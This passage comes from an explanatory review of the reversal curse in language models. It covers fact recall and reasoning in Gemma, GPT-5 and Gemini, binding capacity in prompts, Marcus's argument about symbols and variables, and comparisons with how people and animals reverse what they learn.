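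The table shows the percentage of facts in each category. The rows leave out a few facts that models worked out without having stored them.

| Model | Missing from the weights | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
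| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |

Larger Gemma models stored many more facts, but those with 4 billion or more parameters still failed to recall about 30% of all facts despite having stored them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored almost all the facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall.

Reverse questions caused many of these failures. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the order of the text and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Of the facts the larger models failed to recall directly, they got 40–50% wrong only in reverse and another 15–30% wrong in both directions.

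The nine-point gap is far smaller than the one in the fine-tuning experiments, where models scored close to 100% in one direction and zero in the other, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse what it learns. The "order of the text" is the order in one Wikipedia passage, and other pages may state the same fact the other way round. A model that could never reverse a fact, but recalled 82.9% of the facts in any order it had seen, would match GPT-5's reverse score if about 89% of the facts appeared in both orders somewhere in its training text.

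Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form, with four options. Reverse questions were then no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. The researchers conclude that the models know the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Lin and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from smaller models. The same objection applies to both studies, because a model can answer a reverse question by looking up each option in the direction it learned.

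### Why famous facts are a weak test

If training text states a fact in both orders, a model can store each order separately and never need to reverse the fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this. In its experiments with controlled data, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical once training included both orders.

The more famous a fact is, the more likely it is to appear in both orders in training data. The best-known example of the reversal curse is no longer a fair test, because newer models have probably trained on articles about the curse that say Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, with her name first.

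*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He et al., 2025) could check the effect of fame directly because it used OLMo 2, an open model family with public training data. The study counted how often each name appeared in 11 terabytes of this text, then asked the model to confirm facts about symmetric relations such as marriage, where "Is A married to B?" and "Is B married to A?" have the same answer.

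When one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's at most 1,000 times, the 32-billion-weight model confirmed 70.9% of marriages if the question put the common name first and 45.0% if it put the rare name first. For siblings, the figures were 78.6% and 67.5%. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference (66.6% and 67.3% for spouses, 78.0% and 77.9% for siblings). A test that used only famous couples would therefore have missed the effect of name order.

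He and colleagues suggest that well-known people tend to be the subjects of sentences, so their names come first. But they counted names, not how often the text stated each fact in each order. They also report results only for true statements, so a model that answers yes more often when a question opens with a familiar name would produce the same gap.

Fame matters for recall in newer models too. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in Calderon and colleagues' test and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. Calderon and colleagues analysed popularity and direction separately, so these figures don't show how well the model reverses rare facts.

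### Checking candidates in the direction the model learned

A model that reasons before answering can get round one-way storage. Suppose that its weights lead from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where the band played its first gig, but not from the club to the band. Asked which famous band played its first gig there, the model can proceed as follows:

1. It recalls that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester.
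2. It lists well-known bands from Manchester.
3. For each band, it recalls where the band first played.
4. It answers with the band whose first venue matches.

Every step uses a fact in the direction the model learned it. Lin and colleagues had already noted that a model could supply its own answer options in this way.

Models combine recalled facts poorly unless they write them down first. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models to say which of two invented people had studied the higher-ranked subject, out of 100. After training on examples about 50,000 people, the models were right 53.9% of the time when they answered immediately, barely better than guessing, and 99.6% of the time when they first wrote down both subjects.

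The method depends on a clue that narrows the search. Checking a dozen Manchester bands at 20 tokens each takes 240 tokens. A birth date is no clue to a person's name, so finding one of Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 invented people by birth date would mean checking 50,000 of them on average, or a million tokens.

Longer lists also give more chances for a false match. If a model confirms 2% of wrong candidates, it avoids false matches 80% of the time on a list of 12 (0.98¹¹), but only 14% of the time on a list of 100 (0.98⁹⁹).

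### What reasoning does in practice

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from nine points to two, raising recall of stored facts by 12 points for forward questions and 19 for reverse ones. The gap narrowed in most of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash or models from the Gemma family. The Gemma models had no special training in reasoning and were only told to think step by step. This instruction made the three larger Gemma models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less consistent.

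In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts missing from its weights. Checking candidate answers would produce this pattern, because a model can only confirm a fact it has stored. But anything else that makes stored facts easier to recall would produce it too, so these results don't show that GPT-5 was checking candidates.

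Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked at what models write when they reason about simple factual questions. The models tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for searching, and rarely wrote a logical derivation.

They then tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. First, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the text contains. But no amount of filler helped as much as real reasoning, and adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made results worse.

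In the other test, they extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but it succeeded after listing the kings in order, and also when given the list without the tenth king. GPT-4 finds the previous Bible verse in a similar way, since in both cases the model reaches the answer by a route that its training text supports.

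The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be wrong. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They did not test reversed facts separately.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't reason as well as they could by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. Future models may therefore answer more reversed questions correctly even if they store facts the same way. To measure reversal itself, researchers would need to teach a recent model invented facts in one order and compare its answers to the reversed questions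 with and without reasoning.

### How many bindings a model can hold

For bindings in a prompt, the main evidence on model size comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha. They gave models prompts that assign a one-word task to each of several entities, then asked for one entity's task. They increased the number of entities until recall fell to the midpoint between the model's score with a single binding and chance, which was 4%. For a model that recalls a single binding 96% of the time, that midpoint is 50%.

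They measured full recall curves for 12 models with up to about 3 billion weights. Eleven of these reached the halfway point within the test's range, and their capacity followed the rule

K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

where K₅₀ is the number of bindings at the halfway point, N is the number of weights and c is a constant. A model ten times larger would hold about 6.6 times as many bindings. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so the true factor could be anywhere between 5 and 18.

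Individual models can be far from the rule. It gives about 14 bindings for a model with 1.3 billion weights, but Meta's OPT model of that size reached 38. The 11 models come from only four families, and Ravulapalli and Chadha found the rule after looking at the data, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

Size also matters less if a task requires more reliable recall. The fitted curves were generally shallower for models with higher capacity, which means that their recall starts to decline well before the halfway point. If r is the share of single-binding performance that a model must keep, the curves give

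K_r = K₅₀ · ((1 − r)/r)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the decline. Take two hypothetical models within the observed range of steepness, one with a K₅₀ of 5 and a β of 1.8, the other with a K₅₀ of 30 and a β of 0.8. At the halfway point, the second model holds six times as many bindings. If they must keep 75% of their performance, they can hold 2.7 and 7.6 bindings, a difference of less than three times.

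### Different results in a wider comparison

Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared 30 models with up to 12 billion weights. For this comparison they used a coarser measure, the smallest tested number of bindings at which recall fell below the halfway point. The test could not measure more than 24 bindings. They excluded the smallest Pythia model because it could hardly recall a single binding.

In the Pythia family, size made almost no difference. The model with 410 million weights reached 3 bindings, and those with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion reached 4, 6, 4 and 4. Under the rule for small models, capacity would have grown about 16-fold over this range. Qwen2.5 models improved much more, from 3 bindings at 0.5 billion weights to 10 at 1.5 billion and at least 24 at 3 billion, but the 7-billion-weight model reached only 16.

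The way a model was built seemed to matter more than its size. The 17 models with training recipes from before 2023 had a median of 3 bindings, while the 12 newer ones had a median of 16. But the older 6.7-billion-weight OPT model reached the maximum of 24, and the newer OLMoE reached only 6. A recipe includes things like the training data, the architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens, so comparing old and new recipes doesn't show which of these helped. Later training to follow instructions made no difference in OLMo 2, the only family that allowed a comparison, since every version reached 16.

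The two measures give different results for newer training recipes. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no detectable advantage for newer recipes among the small models with full recall curves, after accounting for size. But only three of those 11 models used newer recipes, so the analysis could easily have missed an advantage. The results also differ for GPT-2, which reached 3 bindings in the wider comparison but failed to recall even one reliably in the other test. Full recall curves for models above 3 billion weights would help resolve these differences.

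The number of bindings a model can handle may depend as much on its training as on its size. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a transformer with only 5 million weights directly on the task, and it learned to handle between three and four bindings. The rule for small models would have predicted 0.14, but a capacity below one binding is meaningless, and the two figures measure different things. The result still shows that a very small transformer can learn to keep several bindings apart.

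The strongest models of 2026 are far larger than any of these and were trained on much longer prompts. GPT-6 Astra's high score at finding items in very long prompts suggests that a limit of 16 or 24 bindings doesn't apply to such models, although finding items is a different task.

### Lost bindings and unreachable ones

Ravulapalli and Chadha use a simple formula to show why recall scores can't separate bindings that a model has lost from those it still holds but fails to retrieve. Suppose that a model retains a binding with probability s, retrieves a retained binding with probability a, and otherwise guesses, with a chance b of being right. Its recall is then

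recall = b + (1 − b) · s · a

If the chance rate b is 4%, a recall of 52% means that s · a, the share of bindings stored times the share of those retrieved, is 0.5. The model could have lost half of the bindings and retrieved all the rest, or kept every binding and retrieved only half. Either lost bindings or failed retrieval alone could explain any recall curve between chance and 100%.

What a larger model would fix depends on why small models fail. They may need more room to store bindings if they lose them, but better retrieval might be enough if they keep bindings they can't access. For facts in the weights, Calderon and colleagues could distinguish lost from inaccessible information by restoring the original passage. For bindings in a prompt, researchers can intervene on the activations, as in the patching experiments on binding IDs. Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment with character traits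 gives an example of information that a model holds but can't use for ordinary questions.

### Whether similar entities cause the errors

One possible explanation for limited capacity is crosstalk, in which a model might easily confuse entities with similar vectors. The wider comparison across models seemed to support this, since models whose entity vectors overlapped less tended to hold more bindings. But the 29 models come from only ten families, and the researchers no longer have the program that produced these measurements.

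Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore tested the idea on individual answers from seven models. They predicted which questions a model would get wrong, first from the entity's place in the list alone, then from both its place and the overlap between entity vectors. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen error received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from place alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843, depending on the model. Adding overlap barely changed these scores, with differences between −0.0005 and +0.0048.

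Overlap didn't predict the wrong answers either. If overlap caused the confusion, a model's wrong answer should often be the task of the entity whose vector overlaps most with the correct entity's vector. This happened in 12–19% of errors, compared with 20% expected by chance.

One possible reason is that there was little overlap to begin with. In the eight models checked for this, the vectors for different entities were almost at right angles after the researchers removed the part that encodes position.

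The test doesn't rule out crosstalk between binding labels. The researchers measured each vector at the entity's name, before the model had processed its task, so the vector could not contain the task. It could still contain a label that the model later matches with the task. If these labels depend on order, an entry's place in the list would predict how blurred its label becomes better than similarity between names would. But neighbouring entries were no more likely than chance to supply the wrong answer, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that they often did. An important difference is that this test put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question. Its models recalled the start of the list best and showed no advantage for the end.

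## Whether the failures count against symbol-like storage

The reversal curse is the basis of a short argument against symbol-like storage:

1. If a network stored "A is B" as symbols, it could use the fact from either end.
2. A language model trained on "A is B" can't produce A when given B.
3. So the model doesn't store the fact as symbols.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "A is B" implies "B is A". Critics have grounds to question all three assumptions.

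### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2023 essay on the results of Berglund and colleagues. He blames the failure on a lack of variables and operations over them. Variables let a system apply a rule to cases it has never seen. Without them, it is "out of luck" beyond its training examples, and no training set can cover every real-world case. He calls today's networks "pointillistic masses of blurry memory" because their answers depend on the exact question and on what happened to be in the training data. The failure looks worse because the relationship is so simple and the training data must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships.

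Marcus (2003) made the argument long before large language models existed, using an example very close to the reversal curse in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001). Anyone who learns that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon also knows that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil. Marcus argued that Geoffrey Hinton's network for learning family relationships could not make this inference, although Hinton had never tested the network on such a case.

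The reason is back-propagation, the standard method for working out how to change a network's weights. Hinton's network had a separate unit for each person. The change to a weight leading out of an input unit is proportional to that unit's activation, so the weight stays the same whenever the unit is off. Among the output units' errors, only the error of the unit a weight leads into affects the change to that weight. Learning to go from Dweezil to Moon therefore doesn't teach the network to go from Moon to Dweezil. The same happened in the toy matrix, where training on "Tom Mary" never changed Mary's row.

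Marcus demonstrated the problem on an even simpler task. He trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. When he gave it 1111, it usually returned 1110. He accepts that this is a reasonable inference from the examples, but people shown similar ones answer 1111 because they apply a copying rule to every digit. Even seven-month-old infants seem to pick up abstract patterns. After listening to sequences such as "ga na ga" for two minutes, they could tell new sequences with the same pattern from ones with a different pattern, although all the syllables were new.

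Marcus objected that the usual training methods, given a limited set of examples, don't reliably produce a network that copies any input. He did not claim that neural networks can't represent rules, and he pointed out that such a network has essentially the same wiring as a copying circuit in a computer.

Part of this argument doesn't carry over to transformers. Wang and Sun's models learned to reverse facts when each entity had its own vector, which is much like having its own unit. They probably succeeded because they used the same vectors for reading and predicting, but they failed once the entities had two-token names.

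### Symbols that work in one direction

The idea that symbols must work both ways has support from neuroscience. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, call reversibility a necessary but not sufficient property of symbols. Someone who knows the word "dog" can think of the animal on hearing the word and of the word on seeing the animal. But this example concerns the link between a symbol and what it stands for. A fact about Tom and Mary links two people who already have names, and a system could have good symbols for both and still store that link in only one direction.

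Computer programs do this all the time. In the programming language Python, a programmer can store a fact in a structure called a dictionary:

mother = {"Tom Cruise": "Mary Lee Pfeiffer"}

A purely symbolic store can fail the two-way test. In a dictionary that maps people to their mothers, mother["Tom Cruise"] returns his mother's name, but mother["Mary Lee Pfeiffer"] produces an error because her name is stored only as a value. A language model could fail the test for the same reason, and Nanda's account of the reversal curse as a one-way lookup is consistent with this.

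The comparison with a dictionary is limited. A program can search all the entries until it finds Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and the same code works for any name. It can also build a second dictionary with every entry reversed. A language model can check candidate answers, but it has no known way of going through its memory entry by entry. A one-way index explains why a model can't answer a reverse question immediately, but not why it lacks a general method for finding the answer more slowly.

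Marcus also replies to this objection, arguing that looking something up in a table is not an operation over variables. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel contains no rule that could apply to a fifth person. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the same book, Marcus (2003) treats whether networks use "symbols" as largely a matter of definition. He cares about which representations a system has and what it can do with them.

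The dictionary example therefore defeats the short argument as it stands, because a fact can be stored symbolically even if the system fails to reverse it. The example doesn't affect Marcus's main point, which is that the models don't apply a rule of reversal to their stored facts.

Success at reversal would not establish symbol-like storage either. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models trained with hidden tokens store a separate entry for each direction of a fact. A network can thus pass the reversal test with two unrelated entries for one fact, and a network that has symbols can still fail it.

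### What the models are missing

Models usually can't reverse facts they learn through next-token training on text that states those facts in one order. Exceptions include some of Kim and colleagues' models of invented families. Newer models that reason in writing can recover many facts that they store but fail to recall directly.

A model could fail because it hasn't learned that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", or because it can't retrieve the fact when given Mary's name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* used controlled data to separate these possibilities, and concluded that models learn inverse relations but fail because they are trained left to right. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that the order of the names mattered much more than the wording of the relation.

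The models seem to have a rule relating "husband" to "wife", and they can apply it to a fact in the prompt. They fail to apply it to a fact stored in their weights when the question gives only the name that came second in training. Marcus also sees this as a failure. He knew GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but objected that a model should be able to take an abstraction it has in one context and use it in another.

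### Identity and description

Berglund and colleagues treated "A is B" as a statement of identity, which is symmetrical. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object that sentences in ordinary language are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Even "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. A model that learned to treat both orders as equivalent would lose these differences and get worse at predicting text.

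Other "A is B" sentences can't be reversed because B is a kind rather than an individual, as in "Uriah Hawthorne is a composer". A system has to distinguish individuals from kinds to know which statements it can reverse, and Marcus lists this distinction as a separate part of symbol manipulation. He expects that a system could have some parts without others, so it could have variables and still be poor at telling individuals from kinds.

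The objection explains why training might not teach a model to swap A and B in every sentence. It doesn't explain why the models in Berglund and colleagues' first experiment learned nothing at all about the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a name given a description is

p(name | description) = p(description | name) · p(name) / p(description)

Suppose a text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and 50 of them, including Hawthorne, are composers. Before a reader knows anyone's profession, the chance that a sentence about "a composer" concerns Hawthorne is 1 in 1,000. Once the reader knows who the composers are, it is 1 in 50, or 20 times higher. If the description is "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", which fits only him, the chance is 100%. Even a description shared by many people should therefore make the name more likely.

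A system can also make a fact retrievable from either end without treating the two orders as the same. A record such as (Tom, wife, Mary) shows who is married to whom and in which role, and a database can index it under both names without confusing it with (Mary, wife, Tom). Kitouni and colleagues' transformer did something similar with chains of items. Weissweiler and colleagues themselves accept that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetrical knowledge to be reversible.

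### How well people reverse what they learn

Research on memory for pairs mostly finds that people recall them about equally well in both directions. This counts against another common defence of language models, which is that people have the same problem. The alphabet is harder to recite backwards than forwards, but pairs are a closer match to "A is B".

In a typical experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words, then see one word from each pair and try to recall the other. Kahana (2002) reviewed decades of this work in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*. When both words came from the same pool of common words, accuracy generally didn't depend on which word people had studied first. A 1966 review had already concluded that any asymmetry was very small.

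People usually recall word pairs about equally well in either direction, but there are exceptions. They find it easier to recall an adjective from a noun than a noun from an adjective, whichever word they studied first. Practising only the forward direction also makes the second word easier to produce. In a 1970 experiment, people read one pair aloud every second, which left little time for silent rehearsal. Partway through learning, those tested in the forward direction remembered more. Some of the usual symmetry may therefore come from people rehearsing pairs in both directions as they study, in effect creating their own reversed training data.

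Names and descriptions are closer to the facts used to test language models. In *Cling together, swing together?*, 130 people learned to associate two names with two adjectives. They gave the right adjective for a name 58–61% of the time and the right name for an adjective 55–57% of the time. The researchers weren't studying direction, and accuracy was low either way, but the difference was only a few percentage points. On facts that put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 0.1% when the order was reversed.

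Order matters more when people recall a list. After recalling one word, they are about twice as likely to continue with the next word in the list as with the one before it. For GPT-4, the ratio was more than 80 to 1 in favor of the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* over the previous one. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the human effect is clearly much smaller.

People reverse associations even when doing so leads them to wrong answers. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught people to choose one of two pictures in response to a third. On some questions, the wrong answer was the reverse of a pair they had learned. For example, someone who had learned to choose picture B when shown A might see B and have to avoid choosing A. People were right 54% of the time on these questions and 71% of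 the time on questions without a reversed pair. Guessing would score 50% on both. Training had never rewarded the reversed pairs, so people seem to have reversed the pairs they learned automatically.

Other animals often behave more like language models. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe an experiment in which baboons learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy, then scored 54% when the order was reversed, barely better than chance. In their own study, people and macaques learned to associate pictures with sounds over three days. The researchers then scanned their brains while presenting some mismatched pairs. In the 31 people, mismatches produced a surprise response whether the pair appeared in the learned order or in reverse. In the macaques, mismatches did so only in the learned order, but this experiment included just two macaques.

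Navarro and Wasserman describe a theory that pigeons find reversal hard because they treat the same picture as two different things, depending on whether it is the cue or one of the choices. This closely resembles Wang and Sun's account of transformers. In some experiments, pigeons were more likely to reverse what they had learned if they also practised matching each picture with itself. Identity statements similarly helped Ma and colleagues' models. The extra training didn't readily help when the pigeons had two pictures to choose from. Pigeons and models could also behave similarly through different mechanisms.

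Marcus dismisses comparisons with human memory in a footnote, arguing that nobody would accept a calculator that made human mistakes. He didn't need to dismiss them, because the evidence on people largely supports him. Human memory does, however, count against the stricter requirement that a symbol-like store hold each fact only once.

Equal accuracy in both directions doesn't show whether people store one link or two. Kahana writes the change in a memory matrix W after studying a pair with vectors a and b as

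change in W = γ_f b aᵀ + γ_b a bᵀ

The first term lets a retrieve b, and the second lets b retrieve a. With only the first term, the matrix has the reversal curse. If the strengths γ_f and γ_b are equal on average but vary independently, people will do equally well in both directions overall but often remember a given pair in only one. If they recall 50 of 100 pairs in each direction, they would recall about 25 pairs both ways with independent links, but close to 50 with a single link. Two results favour a single link. Kahana tested each pair twice and found that success in one direction predicted success in the other almost perfectly. Caplan et al. (2006) describe the correlation as nearly as high as when both tests go in the same direction.

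That finding comes from tests with unrelated words. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, compared unrelated pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", with meaningful ones, such as "hunter" and "forest". They tested people on the pairs repeatedly, switching direction each time. With unrelated pairs, people improved on every test, so practice in one direction also helped in the other. With meaningful pairs, they improved only when a test repeated an earlier direction, which suggests a separate link for each direction.

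Most facts that people ask language models about are meaningful. If people store meaningful facts as two links, finding two entries in a model is weak evidence that it lacks something people have. Unlike models, people acquire the second link without separate training. Researchers could also run the alternating test on language models by training further on one direction of a fact and checking whether the other improves.

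### What the argument doesn't reach

The reversal curse concerns facts stored in the weights, but most of the evidence that directions act as variables comes from facts given in the prompt. Marcus lists five things a system needs in order to work with variables. The table applies his list to both kinds of knowledge.

| Requirement | Facts in the weights | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Keep variables separate from their values | Little evidence in large models | Labels have the same effect with different names |
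| Represent relations between variables | Relation matrices in some small models | Models can follow a chain of assignments |
| Bind a value to a variable | Mostly links from source to target | Binding IDs |
| Apply an operation to any value | Reversal usually fails | Reversal works for invented names |
| Learn relations from examples | Sometimes, in small models | Yes, given varied enough training data |

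Marcus describes a model's success with a fact in the prompt as template matching. But a template whose slots accept any name works much like a rule with variables. A fixed pattern of words is also an unlikely explanation, because in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, swapping two labels changed the answer as predicted while the prompt stayed the same.

These labels become harder to tell apart as a prompt gets more crowded, but that alone doesn't mean they aren't variables. Marcus himself compares a variable to a bucket whose contents represent its value, so that filling it halfway sets x to 0.5. Suppose the contents can't be measured perfectly, and the error is typically 2.5% of the bucket's height. With 5 evenly spaced levels, a reading is almost always closest to the right one. With 10 levels it is right about 95% of the time, and with 20 only about 68%, apart from the levels at the ends.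 Most mistakes confuse a level with a neighbouring one. The bucket is still a variable, and pouring its contents into another bucket still copies any value.

People have similar limits. They can hold only a few objects in working memory and sometimes attach a colour to the wrong shape, but nobody concludes from this that they can't represent which colour goes with which shape. So a limit on the number of bindings is not by itself a sign that models work in a fundamentally different way from people.

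An operation that depended on which items it was handling would be evidence against variables. A model that falls back on matching names in a crowded list can still be following a general rule, if the matching works for any name. Bogdan and Lindsey's results are harder to reconcile with variables, because the model represented a character trait differently depending on whose description it was processing.

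### Three views of variables in language models

On one view, which is close to Marcus's, language models have no variables and depend on how well their training examples cover each case. They should therefore fail outside those examples whether a fact is in the weights or in the prompt, and binding IDs taken from one task should be of little use in another. This view predicts the failure of Allen-Zhu and Li's models to reverse new facts after seeing tens of thousands of examples, but not the successful transfer of binding IDs between tasks. Small transformers that learned to follow assignments in new programs also count against the claim that next-token training can't produce variables, though not against Marcus's more careful claim that it often doesn't.

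Models may use **approximate variables**, with reusable labels and general operations, but labels that are imprecise and partly depend on content. If so, accuracy should fall gradually as prompts get more crowded, and models should confuse items whose labels are close together. Experiments on binding have found both, although Ravulapalli and Chadha found no link between errors and similar entity vectors. Weissweiler and colleagues offer a reason why such variables might suit language. Patterns such as "X is the new Y" have slots that accept many words but not every word, and their use depends on frequency and similarity. For example, "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" makes sense, but "Orange is the new oil" doesn't.

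The reversal curse is the main problem for this view as an account of all knowledge in a model. If the weights held an imprecise but reusable version of "A is B", training on the fact should make A at least slightly more likely given B. Berglund and colleagues found no such increase across model sizes. Imprecision can explain a small increase, but it doesn't easily explain the lack of one.

One view is that language models can bind variables only in the prompt. If so, a model should pass the two-way test on facts in its prompt and fail it on the same kind of fact stored in its weights. GPT-3's results fit this prediction, and Lampinen and Chaudhry found a similar but less absolute advantage for prompts. The view also explains why writing out an intermediate fact helps, since this moves the fact from the weights into the text, where the model can bind it to other things.

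The word "only" is too strong, however. Kim and colleagues found relations that worked in both directions in the weights of some small models, and Wang and Sun trained transformers to reverse facts about entities without names. Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment also shows that not everything in a prompt behaves like a variable.

The evidence best fits a combination of the last two views. Models appear to have approximate variables for facts in the prompt, but ordinary next-token training mostly stores facts in the weights as one-way entries. Marcus is therefore largely right about how these models store facts, but his argument doesn't show that they lack any variables. The conclusion about weights is the most likely to change, because researchers have looked for two-way relations mainly in small models trained on invented data.
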